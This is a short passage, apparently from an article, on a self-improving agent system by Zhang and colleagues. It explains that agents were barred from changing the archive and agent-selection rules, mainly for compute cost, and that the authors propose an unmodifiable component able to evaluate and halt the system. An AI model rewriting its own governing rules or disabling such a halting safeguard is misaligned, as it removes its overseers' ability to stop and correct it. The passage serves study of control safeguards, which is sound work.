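Agents also could not change the rules for keeping the archive or for choosing which agent to modify next. Zhang and colleagues fixed these rules because letting the system improve them would have taken too much computing power, and they propose lifting the restriction in future work. Such a limit lasts only until computing becomes cheap enough. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a safeguard that would not depend on cost, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that agents cannot modify.
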